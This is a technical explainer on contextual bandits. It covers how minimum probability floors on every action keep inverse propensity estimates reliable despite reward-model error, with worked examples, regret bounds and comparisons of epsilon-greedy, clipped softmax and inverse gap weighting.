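# Exploration with a minimum probability for every action: reliable estimates, unknown model error and the cost in regret

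## Background: drawing actions at random, recording the probabilities and counting regret

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round, a system receives some information about the current case, chooses one of several actions, and observes the result of that action only. For example, a news site might pick the top article for each visitor, or a clinic might pick a treatment for each patient. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing several machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists documented uses of one family of contextual bandit methods at the ride-hailing firm Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel site Expedia.

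A system observes the results only of the actions it takes, so it can improve only if it sometimes takes actions that look second best. One way to do this is to draw each action at random, keep every action's probability above a fixed minimum (a floor), and record the probability each time. An analyst can then use the log to estimate how other decision rules would have done on the same cases. The drawback is that the system gives up reward whenever it draws a worse action.

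### One round and its record

In each round t, the system observes a context xₜ, which is the information available about the case before it acts, such as a visitor's location and reading history. It then draws an action aₜ from the K available actions according to an action-selection kernel, or sampling rule, p(a|x), which gives the probability of each action a in each context x. Finally, it receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. When the outcome is a click or no click, the reward is 1 or 0.

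A policy π deterministically assigns one action, π(x), to each context x. Designers use the kernel to collect data for comparing policies, and eventually deploy one.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, described a Microsoft system that stores four items for each round: the context, the action, the reward, and the propensity, which is the probability with which the sampling rule drew that action. The propensity is easy to store at the time but hard to reconstruct later, because the sampling rule keeps changing. It must also belong to the action the user saw. At MSN, Microsoft's news portal, editors sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the drawn action, and typical logging systems record only the override. The article is then logged with a probability unrelated to its appearance on the page.

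The kernel may change from round to round in response to earlier rewards. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, allow this provided that, given the context and the log so far, the draw does not depend on the rewards that the various actions would have produced. A random number generator meets this condition automatically, but a human operator can break it by overriding the draw because of something missing from the log.

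### Cumulative regret and simple regret

Let f(x,a) stand for the true average reward of action a in context x. The designer does not know this function, but it is what defines the loss. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall during the run:

cumulative regret = Σₜ [ maxₐ f(xₜ,a) − Σₐ pₜ(a|xₜ) f(xₜ,a) ]

Inside the brackets, the first term is the best average reward available in round t, and the second is the average reward of the sampling rule in force. Simple regret leaves the run out of account and looks only at π̂, the policy that the designer picks at the end. With R(π) for the average of f(x,π(x)) over the contexts that arrive,

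simple regret = max over π of R(π) − R(π̂)

Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, measure cumulative regret against the best action in every context, and simple regret against the best policy in a class that the designer fixes beforehand. Zero simple regret therefore means that the designer found the best policy in that class, which may still be a poor one.

Whether cumulative or simple regret matters more depends on who is affected by wrong choices during the trial. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease, where each wrong choice affects a patient, with a test of cosmetic creams, where the maker cares only about the formula it finally sells. They also prove, for bandits without contexts, that minimizing one kind of regret conflicts with minimizing the other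 in long runs. A method whose cumulative regret grows as slowly as possible, logarithmically in the number of rounds n, takes inferior actions so seldom that its simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n. Sampling all actions equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially. But for small or moderate n, the paper gives cases in which methods designed for low cumulative regret also end with the better recommendation.

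### Estimating a policy that never ran

Suppose that a designer has a log and wants to know R(π) for a policy π that has never been live. The inverse propensity estimate keeps only the rounds in which the logged action happens to match the action that π would have chosen. It divides each of those rewards by the recorded propensity pₜ, and then averages over all n rounds, matched or not:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σₜ 1{aₜ = π(xₜ)} · rₜ / pₜ

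The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 on an action drawn with probability 0.05 counts as 20, to make up for the 19 rounds in 20, on average, in which the system drew something else.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace the estimate back to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and prove that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The proof is short. Fix a context x and average one term of the sum over the random draw of the action:

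Σₐ p(a|x) · 1{a = π(x)} · f(x,a) / p(a|x)

= p(π(x)|x) · f(x,π(x)) / p(π(x)|x)

= f(x,π(x))

The sum in the first line runs over every action that the system might have drawn. Only the term for the action that π would choose remains in the second line, where its probability cancels. Averaging the result over contexts gives R(π). The derivation does not depend on the shape of f, so the estimate requires no theory of why one action works better than another. It requires only the propensities, which the designer set. When the sampling rule changes over time, the same argument holds in each round with that round's probabilities.

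The cancellation requires p(π(x)|x) to be greater than zero. Where the sampling rule never draws the action that π would choose, the log contains no evidence about that action. Agarwal and Kakade point out that if the sampling rule and π systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, any estimator will in general have a bias of order ε, however long the log. Even an estimator that is right on average can give a single estimate far from the truth, because small propensities produce large weights, which increase the variance.

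The method's main advantage is that the same data can be used to evaluate many policies. An A/B test, the usual live comparison, evaluates each policy only on its own random share of the traffic. In a randomised log, each record helps evaluate every policy that would have made the same choice, including policies nobody had thought of when the data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues cite a case in which a log could evaluate a billion policies with as much data as 21 A/B tests would need.

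### Reward models and the two parts of their error

Most systems also use a reward model, such as a linear regression or a neural network, fitted to past data. The model is a function f̂(x,a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context. It is useful because contexts seldom repeat exactly. A doctor may never see the same medical history twice, but a model can use results from earlier patients to predict those of similar ones. A designer could also estimate R(π) from the model alone, by averaging f̂(x,π(x)) over the logged contexts. This estimate would vary less than the inverse propensity estimate because it doesn't involve dividing by small probabilities, but any errors in the model would carry over to it.

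Those mistakes come from noise and model error. Rewards are random, so a model fitted to few of them partly fits the noise. More data reduces this error. For yes-or-no rewards with a true rate near 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.05 after 100 rewards and 0.005 after 10,000. Model error, also called misspecification, remains even with unlimited data because no function of the chosen form equals f. Agarwal and Kakade give the example of a linear regression fitted to rewards that depend on the context in a strongly non-linear way. Its predictions can stay badly wrong however much data is logged, whereas the error of the inverse propensity estimate keeps falling.

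Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, set out two ways to measure model error. The stricter one, here written u, is the largest gap between f and the best function of the chosen form, over all contexts and actions. The weaker one averages squared gaps over the contexts that actually occur. Krishnamurthy and colleagues work with an averaged measure too, and their assumption puts both sources of error into one line. For a model fitted to n rounds, with high probability,

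average of (f̂(x,a) − f(x,a))² ≤ B + ξ(n)

The average is over contexts and over actions drawn from the sampling rule. ξ(n) is the part due to noise and shrinks as n grows. B is the model error, which is fixed and equals zero only when the chosen form can represent the truth. A model within u of the truth everywhere has an average squared error of at most u², but a model with a small average error can still have a large error at an action that the system rarely draws.

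Designers know neither u nor B. Foster and colleagues write that models are typically not exactly correct in practice, and that the size of the error does not appear to be estimable without knowing the true averages. When contexts never repeat, designers cannot check the prediction at a context by averaging many rewards observed there. Guo and Xu list the usual causes of model error: the process behind the rewards is poorly understood, relevant features are unobserved or measured with error, or the practitioner has deliberately chosen a simple model because a richer one would be unstable on little data. The last cause means that accepting model error is often reasonable, and that more careful engineering will not remove it.

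### Five actions and a prediction that nobody checks

Consider a technical-support system that can offer one of five replies, A to E. The reward is 1 if the reply solves the user's problem and 0 if it does not. To keep the arithmetic plain there is a single context, so that all users look alike to the system, and the run lasts 100,000 rounds. At the start, the reward model predicts these success rates:

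| Action | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The model describes replies by shared features such as length and topic, so its estimate for D depends partly on how other replies performed. That estimate could be wrong in a way that no amount of data on A would correct.

A greedy rule always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Here it offers A in all 100,000 rounds. If A's true rate is 0.50, about 50,000 users have their problem solved, and the prediction for A is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose D's true rate is 0.60. D never appears in the log, so the log would look the same if D's rate were 0.30. The inverse propensity estimate for the policy "always D" is zero in both cases, since no record matches. The greedy rule has lost 0.10 per round, or 10,000 solved problems, and its simple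 regret is still 0.10 at the end. Another 100,000 rounds would lose the same amount and leave the simple regret unchanged.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call a false reward function of this kind a decoy. It gives the correct expected reward for the action it ranks best, but that action is not the true best. For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, they proved that the greedy rule can stay on the decoy's action forever if a decoy exists. If none exists, the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically. The probability of getting stuck can be tiny, but not always. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. After one trial of each, the greedy rule abandons the better action permanently with probability 1/4.

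Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy rules succeed when contexts vary enough and the rewards follow a linear model, because different contexts lead the rule to different actions, which spreads the data across actions without deliberate exploration. The support system has only one context and a model of doubtful accuracy, so it can't rely on either condition.

Suppose instead that it offers D with probability 0.05 and A otherwise, throughout the run. D comes up about 5,000 times. At a true rate of 0.60, that gives about 3,000 successes, each with a weight of 20, so the estimate for "always D" is 60,000/100,000 = 0.60. The designer switches to D, and simple regret falls to zero. Cumulative regret falls only from 10,000 to 9,500, because the rule never adapted during the run. If the model had been right about D, the same 5,000 draws would have lost 0.20 solved problems each, or 1,000 in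 total, and would only have confirmed the model's estimate.

### What "safe" covers

Exploration of this kind keeps the estimates valid, because every action has a large enough probability for the log to contain evidence about it. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) expresses this condition as a floor π_min on the probability of every action in every round. It treats the choice of floor as a trade-off between the reward lost to exploring and an effective sample size of T·π_min, where T is the number of rounds. With a floor of 0.01, the support system's 100,000 rounds give an effective sample size of about 1,000 for the rarest reply. Exploration of this kind also bounds the losses when the reward model is wrong, so a modest model error reduces reward by a modest amount per round and cannot lock the system into a bad action unnoticed.

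Authors use "safe" in different senses. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes work on "safe" sampling rules that keep performance acceptable during data collection while still giving reliable estimates, which is close to the sense here. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues uses "safe" much more narrowly, as the name of a switch that stays on as long as the fitted reward model passes an accuracy test. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) summarises the wider literature on safe exploration, in which the system must respect a constraint that is either given from the start or learned with the help of a fallback action known to be harmless.

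A floor imposes no such constraint, and it requires the system to take even its worst action a known share of the time. At a floor of 0.01, about 1,000 users would get reply E. If E could do real damage, the designer would have to remove it from the set before the first draw, because neither valid estimates nor bounded average losses would keep the system from choosing it.

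## How large the smallest probability must be

Small propensities increase the variance of the inverse propensity estimate, and a simple case shows by how much. Take the support system, with its single context, and a policy that always chooses one reply. The sampling rule draws this reply with a fixed probability p, and its true success rate is μ. In each round, the estimate gains a term equal to 1/p if the system drew the reply and the reply solved the problem, and 0 otherwise. The term is 1/p with probability pμ. Its average is μ, since the estimate is unbiased, and

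average of its square = pμ · (1/p²) = μ/p

The variance of one term is therefore μ/p − μ², and averaging n independent rounds divides it by n:

variance of R̂ = (μ/p − μ²)/n

The standard error is the square root. For "always B", with μ = 0.48 and n = 100,000, it comes to the following:

| Probability of drawing B | Expected draws of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.069 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.015 |
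| 1/7 | 14,300 | 0.006 |

The model predicts that B is 0.02 worse than A. At p = 0.001 the standard error is more than three times that gap, so the log gives almost no evidence about which reply is better. At p = 0.02 the gap is 1.3 standard errors, which is still weak evidence, and at p = 1/7 it is 3.5 standard errors. For small p the variance is close to μ/(np), so it depends on n and p only through the expected number of draws, np. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, from either a higher probability or a longer run.

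If the probability changes during the run, the variance depends on the average of 1/pₜ, and the rounds with the smallest probabilities dominate that average. Suppose the system draws B with probability 0.1 for the first 50,000 rounds and 0.001 for the next 50,000. The first half alone gives a standard error of 0.010. The whole log, with equal weight on every round, gives 0.049, so adding the second half makes the standard error about five times larger. An analyst can undo much of this increase afterwards by weighting the rounds unequally. Still, a designer who intends to let a probability fall should plan for the lowest value it will reach. Guo and Xu allow probabilities to fall over time, at a different rate for each action. Their confidence intervals remain valid if the inverse propensities, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern. A fixed floor is the simplest case of their condition.

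### Cover, and an error bound with two terms

When contexts vary, a sampling rule may often draw a policy's action in some contexts and hardly ever in others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues summarise this in one number, the cover of a policy π under a sampling rule p:

V(p,π) = average over contexts of 1/p(π(x)|x)

The cover is 1 if the rule always draws the action that π would choose, and K if it draws all K actions uniformly. Since rewards are at most 1, we can replace μ with 1 in the calculation above, which gives a variance of at most V(p,π) for one term. For "always B" at p = 0.02 the cover is 50, so the bound on the standard error is √(50/100,000) = 0.022. The exact value is 0.015.

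No sampling rule gives every policy a small cover. Five policies each always offer a different one of the five replies, and the probabilities of those replies sum to 1. For each of these policies to have a cover of at most 5, every reply needs a probability of 0.2, which is uniform sampling. Any rule that favours A lowers the cover of "always A" and raises the cover of at least one of the other four.

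A bound on the variance limits the typical error, but a designer who compares many policies also has to worry about the rare estimate that is far off. For n rounds under one sampling rule, Krishnamurthy and colleagues work with a bound that, with high probability, holds for all the policies under comparison at once:

|R̂(π) − R(π)| ≤ √(2 · V(p,π) · ξ) + 2ξ / (smallest p(a|x))

Here ξ is the noise rate from the bound on the reward model. For a finite list of N policies, it is of order ln(N/δ)/n, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The cover term is the ordinary statistical error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other term accounts for the error that one huge weight can cause. It shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but depends on the smallest probability anywhere.

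Suppose that 1% of the support system's users run an outdated version of the product. The sampling rule offers reply D to them with probability 0.001 and to everyone else with probability 0.5. The cover of "always D" is 0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 1,000, or about 12, which seems small. But in 100,000 rounds only about 1,000 users belong to the small group, and about one of them receives D. If that user's problem is solved, the estimate rises by 1,000/100,000 = 0.01, and if not, the group adds nothing to it. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ξ = ln(4N/δ)/n is 0.000113. The cover term is then 0.05, but the smallest-probability term is 0.23 because it uses the probability 0.001 rather than an average over all users.

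If every action has probability at least p, every policy has a cover of at most 1/p. But a cover of V does not guarantee any minimum probability. The action the policy chooses can have probability below q in up to a fraction Vq of contexts, with no limit on how far below.

Every policy on the list needs a reliable estimate, including those the designer expects to lose, because picking the highest estimate favours whichever one erred most on the high side. Suppose the system draws A almost always and E with probability 0.00001. The cover of "always A" is about 1, and its estimate is excellent. In a run of 100,000 rounds, E appears about once, and it succeeds one time in ten when drawn. A single success carries a weight of 100,000 and gives "always E" an estimated success rate of 1.0. This happens in roughly one run in ten, and a designer who picks the highest estimate would then deploy the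 worst of the five replies. A floor on every action makes the estimates reliable for all the policies on the list and for any that somebody thinks of after the run. The estimate for a given π depends only on the probabilities of the actions that π would choose, so E needs no floor if no policy on the list, now or later, would ever choose it.

### A floor that suffices

How low may the floor be before the smallest-probability term starts to matter? Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a result that answers this. Let N be the number of policies under comparison, T the number of rounds and L = ln(4N/δ). Suppose that the cover of the best policy, averaged over the run, is at most α, and that every action in every context has a probability of at least

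√( ln(4N/δ) / (αT) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer can use the log to pick a policy whose simple regret is at most of order √(αL/T).

The floor on p comes from setting the two sources of error equal. Up to constants, the cover contributes √(αL/T) and the largest possible weight contributes L/(pT). The weight term is no larger than the cover term exactly when p ≥ √(L/(αT)). Below this floor, rare but very large weights can account for most of the error. Raising the floor further does not improve the guarantee unless it also lowers the cover. The selection rule in the proof ranks policies by their estimate minus a penalty that grows with the average of 1/p, so a policy with little evidence needs a higher estimate to be selected.

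For the support system with N = 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05, α = 5 and T = 100,000, L = ln(80,000) ≈ 11.3 and the floor is √(11.3/500,000) ≈ 0.0048. Each reply therefore appears at least about 475 times. The number of policies matters little because it enters through a logarithm. A million policies would raise the floor only to 0.0060. The length of the run matters more, since a run four times as long allows a floor half as large.

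One limit of the result is that α describes the best policy, which nobody knows during the run. In the support system, α = 5 means that the best reply comes up about a fifth of the time. If D is the best reply and the system draws it only at the floor of 0.0048, its cover is about 210, and the assumption that α = 5 is false. A designer could put α = 210 into the formula instead, which would lower the required floor to below 0.001. But the guarantee would weaken by a factor of more than six, because the floor protects only against extreme estimates, and accurate estimates also require a small cover.

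The constants are also large. Working through the proof gives a bound on simple regret of 4√(5αL/T), which is 0.21 here, ten times the predicted gap between A and B. So the formula is a better guide to how the floor should scale with N and T than to the accuracy of any particular comparison. The standard error is more informative about accuracy. At a floor of 0.0048, it is 0.032 for "always B", which is still too large to separate B from A using the log.

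### Whether a better estimator removes the cost of 1/p

Since the trouble comes from dividing by small probabilities, one might hope for an estimator that avoids the division. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, showed how far that hope can go. They asked for the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can achieve in the worst case, when nobody has a reliable reward model. The sampling rule, the policy and the distribution of contexts are fixed, and the worst case is over reward functions. If contexts vary continuously, so that none ever repeats exactly, and n is large enough, their lower bound for a deterministic policy and average rewards between 0 and 1 is

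mean squared error ≥ ( average of σ²/p + average of 1/p ) / (700n)

Both averages are over contexts, p is the probability of the action that the policy would choose, and σ² is the largest noise variance allowed for its reward. The second average is the cover. The inverse propensity estimate matches this bound up to a constant factor, so in general no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The bound shows that the worst-case error must grow with the cover. It does not predict the error in a given run, and its constant of 700 is loose.

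The part of the bound that comes from noise is familiar from estimating any average. The other part is harder to derive. Wang and colleagues consider a setting in which every pair of context and action has a fixed reward, either the maximum or zero, drawn at random in advance. If a context repeated, an analyst would already know the reward of any action tried in it before. But no context repeats, and the reward in one context reveals nothing about the reward in another, so each observation looks like a new coin toss. Averaging these noiseless rewards is therefore as hard as averaging very noisy ones.

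An analyst can rule out such worlds if contexts recur often or if a reward model can predict from one context to the next. Even then, the error depends on 1/p. The support system has one context that recurs 100,000 times, so an analyst can average the rewards of B. The variance is then about μ(1 − μ)/(np), and at p = 0.02 the standard error falls from 0.015 to 0.011. Wang and colleagues find the same dependence for the doubly robust estimate, which takes a model's predictions and uses the weighted rewards only to correct them. Even if the model is perfect, the error contains the average of σ²/p, because averaging out the noise in the rewards requires observing them. A designer therefore can't set a tiny floor and count on the analysis to make up for it.

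### Floors in deployed systems

The clearest documented minimum probabilities come from mobile health trials. HeartSteps V2 was a trial of a phone app that encouraged people to walk. Up to five times a day for 90 days, its algorithm decided whether to send a participant an activity suggestion. It used the data so far to compute the probability that sending one would help more than sending nothing, allowing for the burden on later days. It then sent a suggestion with that probability, after clipping any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of the range. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives the range as 0.1 to 0.8, so the minimum probability was 0.1 for sending a suggestion and 0.2 for sending nothing. The scientific team chose these limits to permit off-policy analysis after the study and to keep the algorithm exploring instead of locking into one policy.

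These floors are about twenty to forty times the support system's 0.0048, mainly because HeartSteps had less data. It learned separately for each participant, from at most 450 decisions. With two actions, uniform sampling has a cover of 2. Putting T = 450 and α = 2 into the formula of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which appeared four years later, gives a floor of 0.075 for two policies and 0.11 for a thousand. The agreement with 0.1 is partly luck, because the formula assumes independent contexts and one person's days are not independent. Still, it suggests that the team's floor was about as low as it could be with so few decisions.

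Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth, comes from the same line of work. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes simulations for it with probabilities clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9 to make analysis after the study easier. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) recommends clipping for the same reason but leaves the choice of limits to the scientific team.

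The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 participants and 140 decisions for each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that on three dates the service could not read its database. For the affected participants, it drew each prompt with probability 0.5, a backup rule the team had fixed in advance. This is convenient for later estimates because 0.5 is a known propensity and well above any floor. At other times the whole service went down, and participants' phones kept using the last schedule they had received; one of these outages affected 23 participants. The right propensity for such a decision is the one in force when the system drew that schedule. A log that paired the action with a newer probability would be wrong in the same way as the MSN log with its locked articles.

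Routing requests among language models is a newer use of contextual bandits, and a minimum probability is not standard there. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each request to one of ten models. It scores each model by predicted reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty while it is still learning, and picks the model with the highest score. The chosen model has a probability of 1 and the other nine have 0, so inverse propensity weighting can't use the live log to evaluate a different routing policy.

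Bao and colleagues also had evidence from before deployment, when they ran 5,000 prompts through all ten models and recorded every reward, so they had no missing rewards to estimate for those prompts. This works because a grader can score ten answers to the same prompt, whereas nobody can both send and withhold a reminder at the same moment. It works less well once live requests drift away from the test prompts, or when the reward is a user's reaction to the one answer shown.

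They also tested a variant that picks a model uniformly at random with probability ε, which gives each of the ten models a probability of at least ε/10. In runs that started without earlier data, the policy it learned scored 70.7 on a routing benchmark, and the standard method scored 69.8. The scores were measured on a separate set of prompts, so they don't include any reward lost to random picks during learning. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar floor in a research method for choosing among the answers of K language-model agents. The method mixes ε/K into every agent's probability and divides by the resulting probability when it corrects its estimates.

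### Solving for the floor

To choose the smallest probability, the designer can start from the decisions that the log has to support. Each decision is written as a comparison between two policies, with the smallest difference that would change it and the contexts it concerns. For the support system, the designer might ask whether B, the runner-up, is really 0.02 worse than A, and whether any of C, D and E is better than A by 0.06 or more, despite the model's prediction.

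A reasonable target for the standard error s is a third of the difference, because a difference of the stated size would then be clearly distinguishable from noise. That gives s = 0.0067 for the question about B and s = 0.02 for the other. The error in A's own estimate adds little as long as the system offers A most of the time.

Then the variance formula, solved for p, gives the probability:

p = μ / (ns² + μ²)

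The designer doesn't know μ, but for p below one half the requirement is strictest at μ = 1, where it becomes 1/(ns² + 1). With 100,000 rounds, the formula gives these values:

| Target standard error | p if μ = 0.5 | p if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

For the question about B, past data support a rate near 0.48, and the formula gives p = 0.10. For C, D and E, the designer distrusts the model and uses the cautious column, which gives 0.024 each. Together the four replies get about 17% of the traffic, and A gets the rest. The minimum probabilities differ because the questions differ, as the minimums for sending and not sending did in HeartSteps.

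The floors must also exceed √(ln(4N/δ)/(αT)), so that no single weight dominates when the designer compares many policies. Here that value is 0.0048 even for a thousand policies, and the floors exceed it. They must also add up to less than 1, with enough left over for the action that the system currently favours. If they don't, the designer can lengthen the run, accept a larger error or drop a question. The designer calculates the reward lost to the floors separately, and may have to return to the list after seeing the result.

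The check on the sum most often fails for questions about small groups. Suppose the designer also wants to know which reply is best for the 5% of users who write from mobile phones, with the same standard error of 0.02. Only 5,000 rounds come from these users, and with μ = 0.5 the formula gives p = 0.22. Five replies can't each have this probability, because the sum would be 1.1. With a standard error of 0.03, the required probability drops to 0.11, which is feasible. The designer needs this floor only for mobile users and can keep the lower floors for everyone else.

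## Sampling rules that keep every probability above a floor

The designer needs a rule that turns any set of predictions into probabilities, because predictions change as data arrives and, in most systems, differ between contexts. In the support system, fixed minimum probabilities for B to E, with A taking the rest of the traffic, would be enough for only one set of predictions. Uniform mixing, softmax with clipping and inverse gap weighting are three rules that work for any set. They differ in how they treat the gap, which is the difference between the highest predicted reward and the predicted reward of another action. In the support system, A has the highest predicted reward, and the gaps are 0.02 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.20 for D and 0.40 for E.

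### Uniform mixing

Uniform mixing, usually called ε-greedy, takes the favourite with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all K actions, the favourite included:

p(a|x) = ε/K for every action except the favourite

p(a|x) = 1 − ε + ε/K for the favourite

The floor is exactly ε/K, whatever the model predicts. With ε = 0.1 and five replies, A has probability 0.92 and the other four have 0.02 each. If the predictions are right, the expected loss per round is 0.02 · (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) = 0.0144, or about 1,440 fewer solved problems over 100,000 rounds, and more than half of that loss comes from E.

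The rule ignores the size of the gaps, so B gets no more draws than E even though the model's predictions for A and B are nearly equal. Near-ties can also cause abrupt changes in the probabilities. If new data moves B's prediction from 0.48 to 0.501, B's probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.92 and A's drops to 0.02. The two replies may be equally good, but because their predictions differ by 0.001, the log will hold plenty of evidence about one and little about the other.

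### Softmax with clipping

A softmax rule makes the probability depend smoothly on the prediction:

p(a|x) = exp(f̂(x,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(f̂(x,b)/τ)

The temperature τ is on the same scale as the rewards. A high temperature brings the rule close to uniform sampling, and a low one brings it close to greedy selection. Actions with equal predictions get equal probabilities, and a small change in a prediction causes only a small change in the probabilities.

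The probability falls exponentially with the gap, so actions with large gaps are rarely chosen. At τ = 0.05 the support system would offer A with probability 0.548, B with 0.367, C with 0.074, D with 0.010 and E with 0.0002. It would offer E about 18 times in 100,000 rounds. For gaps up to 1, the formula guarantees only a floor below one in a billion at this temperature.

Clipping repairs this by raising every probability below a chosen value q to q. With two actions, as in HeartSteps, raising one probability lowers the other, but with more actions the clipped values add up to more than 1. For q = 0.02 the sum here is 1.030, and dividing everything by 1.030 would push D and E down to 0.0194, below the floor. Subtracting the excess from the most likely action, A, avoids this and leaves A with 0.518. When many actions tie for the highest probability, however, subtracting the excess from one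 of them may push it below the floor. Multiplying each softmax probability by 1 − Kq and then adding q always works. With either method, the log must record the final probability, because that is the probability used to draw the action.

### Inverse gap weighting

Inverse gap weighting also lowers the probability as the gap grows, but much more slowly:

p(a|x) = 1 / (K + γ · gap(a)) for every action except the favourite

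The favourite gets the remaining probability, which is at least 1/K because no other action gets more than 1/K. At γ = 0 the rule is uniform sampling, and as γ grows it approaches the greedy rule.

For gaps up to 1, the floor is 1/(K + γ). With five replies and γ = 100, that is 1/105, or about 0.0095. This guarantee requires predictions between 0 and 1. A linear regression can predict 1.3 or −0.2, so the designer should clip its predictions to this range before computing the gaps.

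The following table sets the three rules side by side, assuming that the predictions are right.

| | Gap | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, τ = 0.05, clipped at 0.02 | Inverse gap weighting, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.920 | 0.518 | 0.728 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.367 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
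| Expected loss per round | | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Cover of "always B" | | 50 | 2.7 | 7 |

Inverse gap weighting loses almost twice as much as ε-greedy here, but it draws all four alternatives more often. The comparison is fairer with ε raised to 0.183, so that both rules lose 0.026 per round. Each alternative then has a probability of 0.037 under ε-greedy, and the cover of "always B" is 27, compared with 7 under inverse gap weighting. Over 100,000 rounds, the standard error of the estimate for "always B" is 0.011 under ε-greedy and 0.006 under inverse gap weighting, against a gap of 0.02. The covers of "always D" are nearly equal, at 27 under ε-greedy and 25 under inverse gap weighting. For "always E", ε-greedy does better, with 27 against 45.

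The pattern follows from the formula. The expected loss from drawing an action is its probability times its gap, and gap/(K + γ · gap) is always below 1/γ. So no single action can cost more than 0.01 per round at γ = 100, however bad the model thinks it is. The formula also bounds the cover of any policy π:

V(p,π) ≤ K + γ · (average predicted gap of the actions that π would choose)

A policy that the model estimates to be close to the best therefore has a cover of about K or less, and a policy with a poor estimate has a larger cover.

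The clipped softmax has about the same regret as inverse gap weighting but allocates its draws differently. It gives B more than a third of the traffic, far more than is needed to compare B with A, and leaves D at the floor. If the designer mainly distrusts the prediction for D, inverse gap weighting is the better choice.

Inverse gap weighting handles near-ties better than ε-greedy, although its probabilities can still jump. An action that ties with the favourite gets probability 1/K, here 0.2, and the favourite gets the remainder, about 0.67 if B ties with A. If B then overtakes A, their probabilities swap. But neither falls below 0.2, so the log holds good evidence about both.

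### Bounding regret by prediction error

The slow decline of the probabilities also limits regret. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) proved in *Beyond UCB* that under inverse gap weighting, the expected regret in a round is at most a term of order K/γ plus γ times the squared prediction error. The proof below adapts the one in their later monograph to the form 1/(K + γ · gap).

Fix one context. Let b be the model's favourite, a* the action that is truly best, f̂(a) the predicted reward and f(a) the true one. Adding and subtracting predictions splits the expected regret into three sums:

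f(a*) − Σ p(a) f(a) =

Σ p(a) [f̂(b) − f̂(a)] (the cost of exploring, if the model were right)

+ Σ p(a) [f̂(a) − f(a)] (the average prediction error)

+ f(a*) − f̂(b) (the shortfall of the favourite's prediction against the true best)

The favourite adds nothing to the regret from exploring. Every other action adds gap/(K + γ · gap), which is below 1/γ, so the total is at most (K − 1)/γ. This step relies on the kernel's formula, because an action's probability must fall at least as fast as one over its gap to keep bad actions from adding too much regret.

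**The average prediction error.** For any number z,

z ≤ 1/γ + (γ/4) z²

because the right side minus the left is the square of 1/√γ − √γ·z/2. Applying this to each error and averaging gives at most

1/γ + (γ/4) Σ p(a) (f̂(a) − f(a))²

Any kernel would do here, since it enters only as the weights of the average.

**The shortfall against the true best.** This equals the model's error on a*, which is f(a*) − f̂(a*), minus the gap of a*. The error counts in full, although the system draws a* only with probability p(a*). The same inequality, with p(a*) built in, reads

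z ≤ 1/(γ p(a*)) + (γ/4) p(a*) z²

The last term is one of the terms in the weighted average of squared errors, so it is no larger than that whole average times γ/4. For the other term, the kernel guarantees 1/p(a*) ≤ K + γ · gap(a*), and therefore

1/(γ p(a*)) ≤ K/γ + gap(a*)

Subtracting the gap of a* leaves K/γ.

Adding everything up,

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/2) Σ p(a) (f̂(a) − f(a))²

Foster and Rakhlin get γ/4 in place of γ/2 because the error on a* appears with opposite signs in the average error and in the shortfall, so part of it cancels.

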